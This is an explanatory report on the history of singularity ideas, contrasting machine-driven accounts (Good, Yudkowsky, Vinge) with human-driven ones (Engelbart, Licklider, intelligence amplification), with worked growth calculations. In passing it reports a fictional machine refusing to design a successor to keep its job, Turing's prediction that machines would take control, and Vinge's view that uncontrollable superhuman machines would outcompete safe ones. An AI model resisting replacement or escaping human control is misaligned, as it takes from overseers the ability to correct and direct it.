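# Machine-driven and human-driven accounts of the technological singularity

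## What it means for machines or people to drive the change

The technological singularity is a supposed transition after which technological change outruns unaided human understanding or control. Mathematicians, engineers, novelists and philosophers have written about it since the 1950s, and they disagree about whether it is possible, when it might come and what would cause it. Some expect machines that design better machines to cause it. Others expect people to remain the source of progress, with better tools, altered biology or greater numbers. Still others expect people and machines to merge, or treat society as a whole as the thing that improves.

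The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of electronic computing, by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

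Ulam reports the conversation in one sentence, without giving its date or saying which of the two men chose the term. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it approaches no limit, finite or infinite, but Ulam does not explain how strictly either man meant the term. The sentence comes straight after a different worry of von Neumann's, that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, and it does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata, but Ulam describes that work three pages later without connecting it to the singularity.

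Ulam also wrote the sentence quickly and from memory. In the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), he told J. Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study, that he had written the first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline. That draft already contained the sentence, and Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word".

Von Neumann's 1955 Fortune essay, *Can We Survive Technology*, gives some idea of what he may have had in mind. He wrote that the industrial revolution had brought more energy, easier control of human actions and faster communications, each of which made the other two more effective. Greater speed had mostly widened the area of the earth that large undertakings affect rather than shortened the time they take, because human reaction times, habits and other physiological and psychological factors fix most time scales. He expected the resulting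 crisis to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and thought nobody could say how it would end. In this account, people make the technology and their own slowness sets its pace.

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who did most to spread the term, quoted Ulam's sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress" and not of a superhuman intellect. Vinge considered the superhuman intellect essential. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. The term has therefore been used for two different events, a speeding-up of what people already do and the arrival of something more intelligent than people.

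### The vocabulary

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses of the word. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Ulam's sentence fits the loose sense. Chalmers adopted the moderate sense, which includes machines by definition. Comparing machine-driven and human-driven accounts requires a definition that leaves the cause open, such as one based on human understanding or control.

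The common complaint that nothing in the real world becomes infinite is a good objection to the strict sense of "singularity" but has little force against the others. In the slides of his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) pointed out that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, not necessarily one where something becomes infinite. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and beyond which things are harder to know.

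Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers defined the machine version as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The British statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for the runaway improvement he expected once a machine could design better machines. Recursive self-improvement is the more general process, in which a system's gains in ability speed up its next gains. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "seed AI" to mean a program, possibly far below human level, that can rewrite and improve itself.

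A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, and a soft one lasts years or decades. In his 2005 talk, Vinge said that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning signs, and that people living through a soft one might disagree about when it began and ended. Vinge contrasts AI with intelligence amplification (IA), which means increasing people's mental abilities through tools, networks, interfaces or biology.

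Much of the early argument took place among transhumanists, who hold that people can and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of body, mind and lifespan. The extropians were a transhumanist group around Max More and the magazine *Extropy*, and their mailing list carried much of the debate in the 1990s. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American transhumanist sources from the 1960s onward on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. She found three conceptions of the posthuman future, with different ideas of who or what makes history.

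### Three questions about a driver

To say that machines or people "drive" progress can mean that they find better designs, that they choose the aims and so decide what counts as better, or that the improvements increase their own abilities. An author may take a position on one of these and leave the others open.

A company that wants faster computer chips could get them by giving its chip designer a better computer, paying for a drug or implant that improves her own memory, or replacing her with a program.

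| | Who does the work | Who chooses the aims | Whose abilities grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets a better computer | She does, and the computer runs her calculations | She and her employer | Hers, while she is at the computer |
| Her own memory improves | She does | She and her employer | Hers, wherever she goes |
| A program replaces her | The program | Her employer, if the program does as it is told | The program's |

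In all three cases the firm may get a faster chip. The cases differ in what happens once that chip is available for designing its successor.

The replacement case gives the most extreme projection. In a 1996 post headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky started from the rule of thumb that computer power doubles every two years. If the researchers themselves run on computers, each doubling takes two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them, and makes the researchers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so on paper computer power becomes infinite four years after the researchers reach human equivalence.

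Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and credits an earlier version, from 1985, to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. He treats it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, since a machine might think faster without thinking any better. He grants that physics rules out the infinity, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

Before Yudkowsky made his calculation, the economist Robin Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that faster computers alone would more than make up for any such difficulty. Hanson (1996) answered that computer power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had given no argument that computer power would go on doubling every two subjective years.

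If every doubling needs twice as much design work as the one before, researchers whose speed doubles each time only keep pace, and each doubling still takes two calendar years. If every doubling needs three times as much work, the intervals lengthen from two years to three, then four and a half. Replacing human designers with a program therefore does not by itself determine whether there is a runaway.

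Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* is more precise about which work the program takes over. It describes a "chip technology feedback loop" in which AI improves the quality of AI chips. Its central example is the automation of all cognitive research and development at NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies. "Cognitive" excludes building the factories and running the machines in them, which would not necessarily speed up just because the designers think faster.

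The designer with the better computer looks at first like a milder form of the same loop, since her computer helps her design a faster chip, which goes into her next computer. A critic named Tim Tyler repeatedly argued to Yudkowsky that Moore's law (the steady doubling behind the two-year rule) is already recursive because chip engineers already use computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky replied by imagining Intel's engineers limited to the computers of 1998. He thought their progress would not slow in proportion to the drop in computing power, because as far as he knew the speed and price of computing were not what held their research back. A reader disagreed in the comments, arguing that the moves from 65-nanometre chips to 45 and then towards 32 had depended on computers that could simulate the designs better.

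Both may be right. Suppose a doubling takes two years, and the designer spends half of that time thinking and half waiting for her computer. A computer that is twice as fast halves the waiting, so the next doubling takes a year and a half, and the one after takes a year and a quarter. The interval keeps shrinking towards one year but never goes below it, because her thinking still takes a year. So the loop is real, and the reader was right that better computers made the newer chips possible. But it leads to steady growth rather than an explosion, unless something also speeds up the human part. Von Neumann's point about human reaction times applies here, because the time people need sets a minimum for each doubling. Machine-driven accounts predict faster growth by removing that limit, and a human-driven account that predicts a comparable speed has to explain how people would get past it.

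Improving the designer's memory enhances the human part of the loop but does not by itself complete the loop. A better memory helps her design better chips, but those chips don't improve her memory unless someone uses them to find the next drug or build the next implant. An enhancement can therefore make one person, or a whole profession, permanently better at the job without leading to a runaway, because the gain does not feed back into what produced it. If the implant contains a chip she designed, the loop is complete. It is then hard to say whether she or the implant is remembering, and the case becomes a merger, in which person and machine form one system and neither alone drives the change.

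Choosing the aims is separate from doing the work. People may keep the choice of aims after they have given up the work, as when a firm that has replaced its designer tells the program to save power instead of gaining speed. Good attached a condition of this kind to his prediction, that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge doubted that the kind of machine Good described would be anyone's tool. A person can also do the work without choosing its purpose, as when a designer does every calculation herself to a specification that a program wrote.

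This report calls an account machine-driven if machines do the work that produces further progress, above all the design of better machines. It calls an account human-driven if people remain the source of that progress, whether better equipped, enhanced or more numerous. These are labels for analysis. The early authors mostly wrote of artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification, and few set out to defend a position under either label. Both labels describe who does the work, and under either one the aims and abilities involved could be those of people or machines.

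The labels also don't sort authors into camps, because one author may give different answers for different stages. Vinge is the clearest case. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than building a mind from nothing, because people already have working minds to build on. His account therefore begins as human-driven, but he argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities. From that point, people as they are now no longer set the pace. In his 2005 talk, he also proposed using amplification to let researchers keep up as the runaway approached. He conceded that this might not slow the transition at all, but hoped it would leave people some thoughtful control over it.

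## Good's self-designing machine and Engelbart's better-equipped researcher

In October 1962, I. J. Good gave a talk in Los Angeles that grew into his paper on machines more intelligent than people. That same month, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, completed a report for the US Air Force on how to make people better at solving problems. Both men imagined a loop in which better tools help produce even better ones. Good expected a machine to take over the design work, while Engelbart wanted to give better tools to the people already doing it.

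### Good's argument

Good had made his central point three years earlier in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture (Good, 1959). He said that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Good added a particular mechanism, in which machines design machines.

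The best-known version came later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

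A Gizmodo article about Good calls this a "simple and elegant proof", but it leaves out a step. The definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any person, but not that it can design something better than itself. The missing step is probably that people will by then have designed something more intelligent than themselves, so a better designer should be able to do the same. Even then, the argument only gives a series of improving machines. An explosion also requires that the improvements not become too small or too slow, the point on which Hanson later challenged Yudkowsky.

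Outdoing "any man" is also different from outdoing everyone who works on a problem. A machine that outdoes any one engineer might still not outdo a whole industry of them. More copies of the machine could make up the difference, but somebody would have to pay for them.

The main objection Good answered was about cost. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. This was a guess. If he was right, the explosion could begin almost as soon as machines reach the human level. If ultraintelligence instead costs a thousand times as much, people might work alongside expensive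 human-level machines for a long time before anyone builds a better one.

Good also mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. His argument therefore covers a machine that rebuilds itself as well as one that designs a successor.

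Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This condition is awkward because people would already have to be able to trust the machine's advice. In 1959 he had said that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In both versions the machines do the work, and Good hoped it would still serve human purposes.

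The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later, Good was less sure. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, or a "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make it redundant.

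Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build a self-designing machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would follow once such a machine existed.

### Cooperation as an interim stage

Good thought that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work might come from people and machines in a very close relationship, which others called "symbiotic" and he preferred to call "biomechanical". In chess, for example, the machine would contribute speed and accuracy, and the person would contribute imagination. But he noted that much of this imagination can be reduced to routine, since ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. The person's share could therefore shrink as programmers learned to write more of it down. Good also expected that by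 about 1980 the successes of such partnerships would encourage large grants for further development, which would help fund the machines that replaced them.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) had named the partnership and described it more fully, comparing it to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He distinguished it from older arrangements in which machines only extended a person's arm or eye, and from automated systems in which people did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. In a symbiosis, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work between decisions, such as testing models and plotting graphs.

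Licklider did not expect this to last. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, also reads him as treating amplified human intelligence as a possibly temporary stage that would still last long enough to deserve thought.

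His case for symbiosis rested partly on a small study of himself. He could find no time-and-motion analysis of scientific thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he needed several hours of calculation to make the results comparable. He then saw what he wanted to know within seconds.

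Licklider's figure of 85 per cent comes from an informal record he kept of his own time, and he soon found that keeping the record was the main thing he did. He hoped that he was not typical but feared that he was. The figure is therefore useful in a worked example but is weak evidence about researchers in general.

### Engelbart's system and what he meant by amplification

Engelbart wanted to build tools for this kind of partnership and have their builders be the first users. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) began by observing that educated people are already "augmented". Everyone relies on language to solve complex problems, because it divides the world into concepts and provides symbols to think with. People also use artifacts, from pencils to computers, and methods for organising their work, and they need training in all of these. Engelbart called the whole an H-LAM/T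 system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He argued that engineers should redesign it as a whole, since a change in one part alters what the others can do.

One of Engelbart's examples is a typewriter with a stylus that copies any passage the writer runs it over. At first it only saves retyping. But a writer who can rearrange old drafts quickly can write down untidy thoughts and sort them out later. She can then keep more elaborate files and use them to follow more complicated procedures. A small improvement in a basic task thus makes more complex work practical, and the new procedures may in turn give her uses for simple abilities that had not helped her before.

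Engelbart's group also tried the opposite by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. The experiment showed only this effect on handwriting, but Engelbart conjectured that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records, discouraged long written arguments and ended up with different concepts.

People joked during the study that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier". The phrase came from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who had meant something closer to Good's machine. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) pointed out that a workman controls a thousand horsepower, although his own muscles supply only about a tenth of one. A mental amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

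Ashby's design depends on treating intelligence as selection. He argued that any random process can produce possible answers, and that the difficulty is in rejecting the wrong ones. Selection can take place in two stages. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green. He has made one yes-or-no choice, or one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits. In the same way, a designer could specify the result he wants and leave a machine to search for the means. Ashby demonstrated this with the homeostat, a device that tried settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until four needles came to rest at the centre. He had not foreseen which settings would succeed.

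In Ashby's amplifier, people choose the aim and the machine does most of the selecting. Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplification" because he was not trying to make people more intelligent. He later accepted it, taking the amplified intelligence to belong to the whole system of person, tools, language and methods, while the person's native intelligence stays the same. The term can therefore refer to a machine that finds answers or to a person better equipped to find them.

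### Bootstrapping

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. One reason was that their progress is easy to check, because a program either works or it doesn't. Another was that people who develop computer tools spend much of their time programming. If the first tools made programming easier, the researchers could use them to write the next ones. He called this positive feedback "regenerative" and wanted to make the most of it.

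Engelbart planned to form a group of four to six people who would work on getting better at their own work. They would begin with simple tools for composing and changing text and other symbols, then work up to programming as a whole. He wanted quick, rough improvements first, so that the group could use them to attempt harder ones. If the tools were good, the programmers would be obviously faster at writing new programs and repairing old ones, so elaborate measurement would be unnecessary. If a year passed without obvious gains, it would be time for more formal science.

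Once this had worked, one group would keep making tools for the researchers, while another turned the results into systems for outside users. Engelbart described the toolmakers as lifting themselves by the bootstraps. He later recalled that he first used the word "bootstrapping" for feeding the laboratory's output back into its own work.

Engelbart did get his laboratory. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes a centre at Stanford Research Institute with several sponsors and a computer that many people could use at once. The centre showed that such tools were practical. It is harder to tell whether each set of tools made the next one come sooner, as a runaway would require. Some 60 years after the report, the Doug Engelbart Institute wrote in *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* that people had barely begun to achieve its potential.

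### The work that remains for the person

Licklider's figure can be used to calculate how far a loop like Engelbart's could go. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, of which 85 are preparation and 15 are thinking. If a computer makes the preparation ten times faster, the project takes 23.5 hours, 8.5 for preparation and 15 for thinking, and the researcher is about 4.3 times faster overall. If the preparation takes no time, the project still takes 15 hours, and she is about 6.7 times faster.

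If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

Bootstrapping doesn't remove the limit. Suppose the project is to design the next generation of tools, and that each generation is no harder to design than the last and makes preparation twice as fast.

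| Generations of new tools | Preparation (hours) | Thinking (hours) | Total (hours) | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 15 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 15 | 57.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 15 | 36.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 15 | 25.6 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 15 | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 15 | 17.7 | 5.7 |

The first generation saves 42.5 hours and the fifth saves less than three. As with the chip designer whose thinking always took a year, the total time approaches the 15 hours spent thinking but never falls below that.

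The result changes if each generation of tools also cuts the thinking time by a tenth. The thinking then takes 15 hours, 13.5, 12.15 and so on, which never total more than 150 hours. The preparation adds up to 170, so an unlimited number of generations fits into 320 hours. A small, repeated gain in the human step can therefore keep the total time finite, which no improvement in preparation alone can do. As a forecast, unlimited generations in 320 hours is no more believable than the infinity in Yudkowsky's calculation.

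Engelbart could answer that the 15 hours are not fixed by biology. He believed that intelligence was unlikely to be what limited a person's effectiveness. In his analysis, even writing a memo involves an "executive capability" for deciding what to plan, draft or revise next. This capability consists of habits, strategies, rules of thumb and intuition. People can improve at least some of these and teach them to others, so that the same brain takes fewer wrong turns. Better notation could help in a similar way.

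He could also object that the calculation assumes the project stays the same. Licklider had noticed that he chose problems based much more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on whether he was intellectually capable of solving them. A researcher who can prepare faster may try 50 designs instead of two, and find one she would otherwise never have reached. Engelbart's definition of augmentation includes solving problems that had seemed insoluble, which a ratio of hours does not measure.

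I think these are good answers to anyone who takes 6.7 as the most that better tools could do for a researcher, but they are weaker as an argument for a runaway. To remove the ceiling, improvements in method would have to keep shortening the human step indefinitely, and Engelbart offered no evidence that they could. He left native ability unchanged, and somebody must still understand what is on the screen.

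The other way to shorten the human step is to give more of it to the computer. In a fictional demonstration in Engelbart's report, a researcher named Joe wants a name and a definition for a new concept. The computer leads him through a series of questions, and he remarks that the computer is now in the "executive seat". Each such transfer makes the partnership faster and the person's part smaller. If these transfers continued until Joe had nothing left to do, the result would be Good's machine. Good remarked of chess that one player's imagination is another's routine, which suggests how this might happen gradually, without anyone deciding to replace the person.

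Human work can limit the speed of Good's loop as well, because designing a machine is only part of producing one. Good thought that simulating a brain's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million. If people still have to raise the money, build the hardware or test it, the time they take limits how quickly one machine can follow another. The same is true of the present automation of AI research wherever people still do part of the work. Good's condition that the machines stay under control could also add a human step. If it means that people must understand each new design before anyone builds it, new generations can't arrive faster than people can understand them.

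## Vinge's four routes to the singularity

Vernor Vinge listed four routes and argued that any of them could lead to the singularity. His list includes both the kind of improvement Good imagined, in which a machine designs machines, and the kind Engelbart imagined, in which researchers build themselves better tools.

### From the fiction to the essay

Vinge came to the subject through amplification. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that amplification was the subject of the first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), whose hero is a chimpanzee with computer-enhanced intelligence. According to a blog post, *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), he also offered the magazine editor John W. Campbell a story about a superintelligent human, and Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vinge later argued similarly that people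 cannot foresee life after the singularity because the new ideas would no longer come from people.

Vinge first used the term "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In its central passage, quoted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he predicted that people would soon "create intelligences greater than our own", and compared what follows to the centre of a black hole. He complained that this made it impossible to write realistic stories about the far future without a nuclear war in between to slow things down. The passage does not specify that the new intelligences will be machines, although "create" suggests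 that they will be built rather than be improved humans.

In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people are the likelier cause of the singularity. The characters have travelled into the future inside "bobbles", sealed fields in which time stops, and those who come out after a certain date in the twenty-third century find the Earth empty. None of them saw what happened, and an alien attack is also possible. The blog post recounts that, among the last achievements before the disappearance, a group of slightly superintelligent people learned to extract antimatter from the sun. Two years later, a more intelligent group found the project boring.

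Hal Finney, a programmer and extropian, noticed that the character who had lived closest to the event attributed it to technology that had given people something like telepathy and was joining them into a group mind, not to advanced AI. In *Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted Finney's reading and agreed that the novel was about enhancement, although he expected the real event to come from AI. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* likewise describes an Earth that "an evolving humanity" has left behind. In *time will tell*, a later interview with Richard Marshall, Vinge named the novel as one of his stories about intelligence amplification. The novel shows that Vinge did not start by assuming that machines must cause a singularity, though it is not evidence of how one would happen.

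### Four routes to one event

In his 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers "wake up" and are more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks wake up together with their users, as one superhuman entity.
- Interfaces become so intimate that the people using them may reasonably count as superhuman.
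- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Computers that wake up on their own would produce a machine-driven singularity. Two other routes would merge people with machines, either through networks that wake up together with their users or through interfaces that turn a person and a computer into one thinker. Using biology to improve human intelligence would leave people driving the change, at least at first.

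Vinge's definition covers all four routes because it requires only that greater-than-human intelligence drive progress, whatever its source. He explained the expected speed-up by comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster than people do would be as far from them as they are from other animals. This argument applies whatever the mind is made of and whether or not it used to be human. In the interview with Marshall, Vinge described how the human-driven version might feel. You might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, and find it as obvious as balancing your cheque book had seemed a few weeks earlier.

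Thinking faster might not be enough, however. Vinge called a mind like ours running at high speed "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would reach a single human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would require a different kind of mind, though he admitted it was hard to say precisely what that mind would be like. A network that only lets people exchange messages faster looks more like weak superhumanity.

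Vinge sometimes stated his claim more narrowly. In a statement to the writer Kevin Kelly, included in Elon University's biography, he called his vision "very narrow" and said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human will soon follow. *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's summary of a talk Vinge gave in 2007, also presents AI as the only driver. Anyone who knew only these versions could reasonably think his account was purely machine-driven.

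Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, and in 2010 he still called the breadth of research one of the strongest arguments that a singularity was likely. But the routes can fail together, as Vinge wrote that all of them except biology depend largely on better computer hardware. If, for illustration, each of the four had a 30 per cent chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. If the three hardware-dependent routes succeeded or failed as a group, the chance would drop to 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent.

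He also suggested that such a joint failure might happen if hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would then have very powerful computers but no superhuman intelligence. On this view, even the routes that keep people involved need machines to take over some of the design work, because otherwise the hardware for the networks and interfaces would never be developed.

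Vinge also based his dates on the hardware trend. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, which gives 2002 to 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

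If computer power doubles every two years, closing a thousandfold gap takes about 20 years and closing a ten-billionfold gap takes about 66. The trend therefore points to 2012 or 2058, depending on how much computing a neuron does. Vinge expected the software to need further time and many false starts. His window applies to all four routes, so a superhuman network of people in 2029 would fulfill his prediction just as a superhuman computer would.

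### Why amplification looked easier

Vinge noticed that people who talked about creating superhuman intelligence usually had an AI project in mind. Work on networks and interfaces seemed more mundane, and most people doing it did not see it as a path to superhuman intelligence. He grouped both as intelligence amplification and contrasted them with AI because they start from existing minds. Every time people find information or pass it on more easily, they have in some sense improved on natural intelligence.

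Some of his proposed projects were modest, such as decision-support programs that took guidance from the user as well as giving it, and local networks with their own "Rules of Order", so that a group could use each member's expertise without the clash of egos. He was most impressed by the Internet. He thought the computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity without the advice that administrators exchanged on Usenet, an early collection of online discussion groups. Progress on the Internet, he wrote, "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly different version of the same essay, omits that remark.

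Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was the easier route because people already have working minds to build on. He found some precedent in the biologist Lynn Margulis's argument that cooperation between organisms is a great force in evolution, and in A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an addition to something simpler based on growing crystals. Vinge called the precedent conjectural, and it is weak support for a claim about engineering.

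Starting from a working mind also has a disadvantage, because nobody designed it to be extended. Vinge met this difficulty when he considered adding a fast connection to the brain alongside its existing senses. He judged this "vastly more intractable" than using an existing nerve, and wondered whether the connection would have to be present while the brain was still forming.

The difficulty of IA also depends on what counts as success. Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that were enough, the singularity would have been under way by 1993. He later conceded to Marshall that people could dispute how intimate the connection must be before it creates "a new category of being". If success only means helping a person think, IA is easy, and Engelbart had achieved it in the 1960s. Vinge needed a much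 harder result, a combination of person and computer that outdoes any unaided mind and then drives further progress.

### Why it was not clearly safer

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer, since it would let people take part in the change themselves. After reviewing his proposals, he was sure only that they deserved consideration and might provide more options. A reader of his draft had warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because people have millions of years of deadly competition behind them, Vinge thought a creature built from nothing might be much more benign. Even an Internet that woke up along with all of humanity could seem like a nightmare to some people.

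This is a good reason not to assume that amplified people would be safe, but it doesn't show that machines would be safer. A machine built from scratch need not inherit human aggression or human sympathy. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines.

He returned to the problem in later talks. Vinge (2005) credited the worry about human nature to his friend Mike Gannis. To reduce the danger, he suggested that governments, which could not ban secret military research on IA, could still encourage public research, and that the benefits should reach as many people as possible. Vinge (2010) did not think that extreme IA would be especially safe if it happened abruptly, but noted that it could also come gradually. He was more hopeful in the interview with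 Marshall, saying that people have a lot of potential for moral improvement and that he found both the IA and Internet routes very attractive.

### How the list changed

Vinge told Blaschke that his basic idea had not changed since the early 1980s, but his weighting of the possible causes had. His lists of causes show some of that change. In June 2008 he published another list in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* summarised it.

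| Route | 1993 essay | 2005 talk | 2008 article | 2010 talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Networks | With their users | The internet itself | With humanity | With humanity |
| Interfaces | Listed | Part of IA | Listed as IA | Part of IA |
| Improved biology | Listed | Part of IA | Listed | No separate entry |
| Digital Gaia | Mentioned in passing | Listed | Listed | Listed |

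"Digital Gaia" is Vinge's name for a world in which tiny networked sensors and processors, built into ordinary objects, together become a superhuman being. People might carry some of these devices but would not have to do any of the thinking, so the new entry adds a second mainly machine-driven route. The network entry changed more than once. In 2005 Vinge asked what would happen if the internet came to life, but his other lists made humanity part of the network.

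By 2010 he also thought humans could contribute less in the long run. He argued that networks, however good they became, would have only a few billion people to connect, while machines had "a lot more headroom". He said biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. He paraphrased the science-fiction writer David Brin's picture of an amplified person, in which computers supply ever more processing power while the organic part supplies desires and goals.

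Vinge nevertheless stood by his dates and saw a possible role for people. He thought people and their early enhancements could keep up with the first events and perhaps influence them. He also suggested that machines might always lack some of the strengths of living things. Even if they did not, they might want to keep ordinary humans around as a backup in case of a disaster that machines could not survive.

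### Human-computer chess teams

One of Vinge's IA proposals, which was easy to try, was that some chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers. By 1993 chess programs could beat almost everyone, and he asked how a person might use the programs' power to get "something even better". He hoped the teams would help IA research as computer entries had helped AI.

Garry Kasparov, the strongest player of the time, organised a version of this in León, Spain, in 1998, where he and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer at hand. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but that their match with computers ended 3–3. The machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

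In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and programs. Grandmasters entered with computers, and Hydra, a machine built for chess, also took part. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Kasparov argued that weak players with a good method had outdone both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse method. An entry that used Hydra won the next tournament, in 2006.

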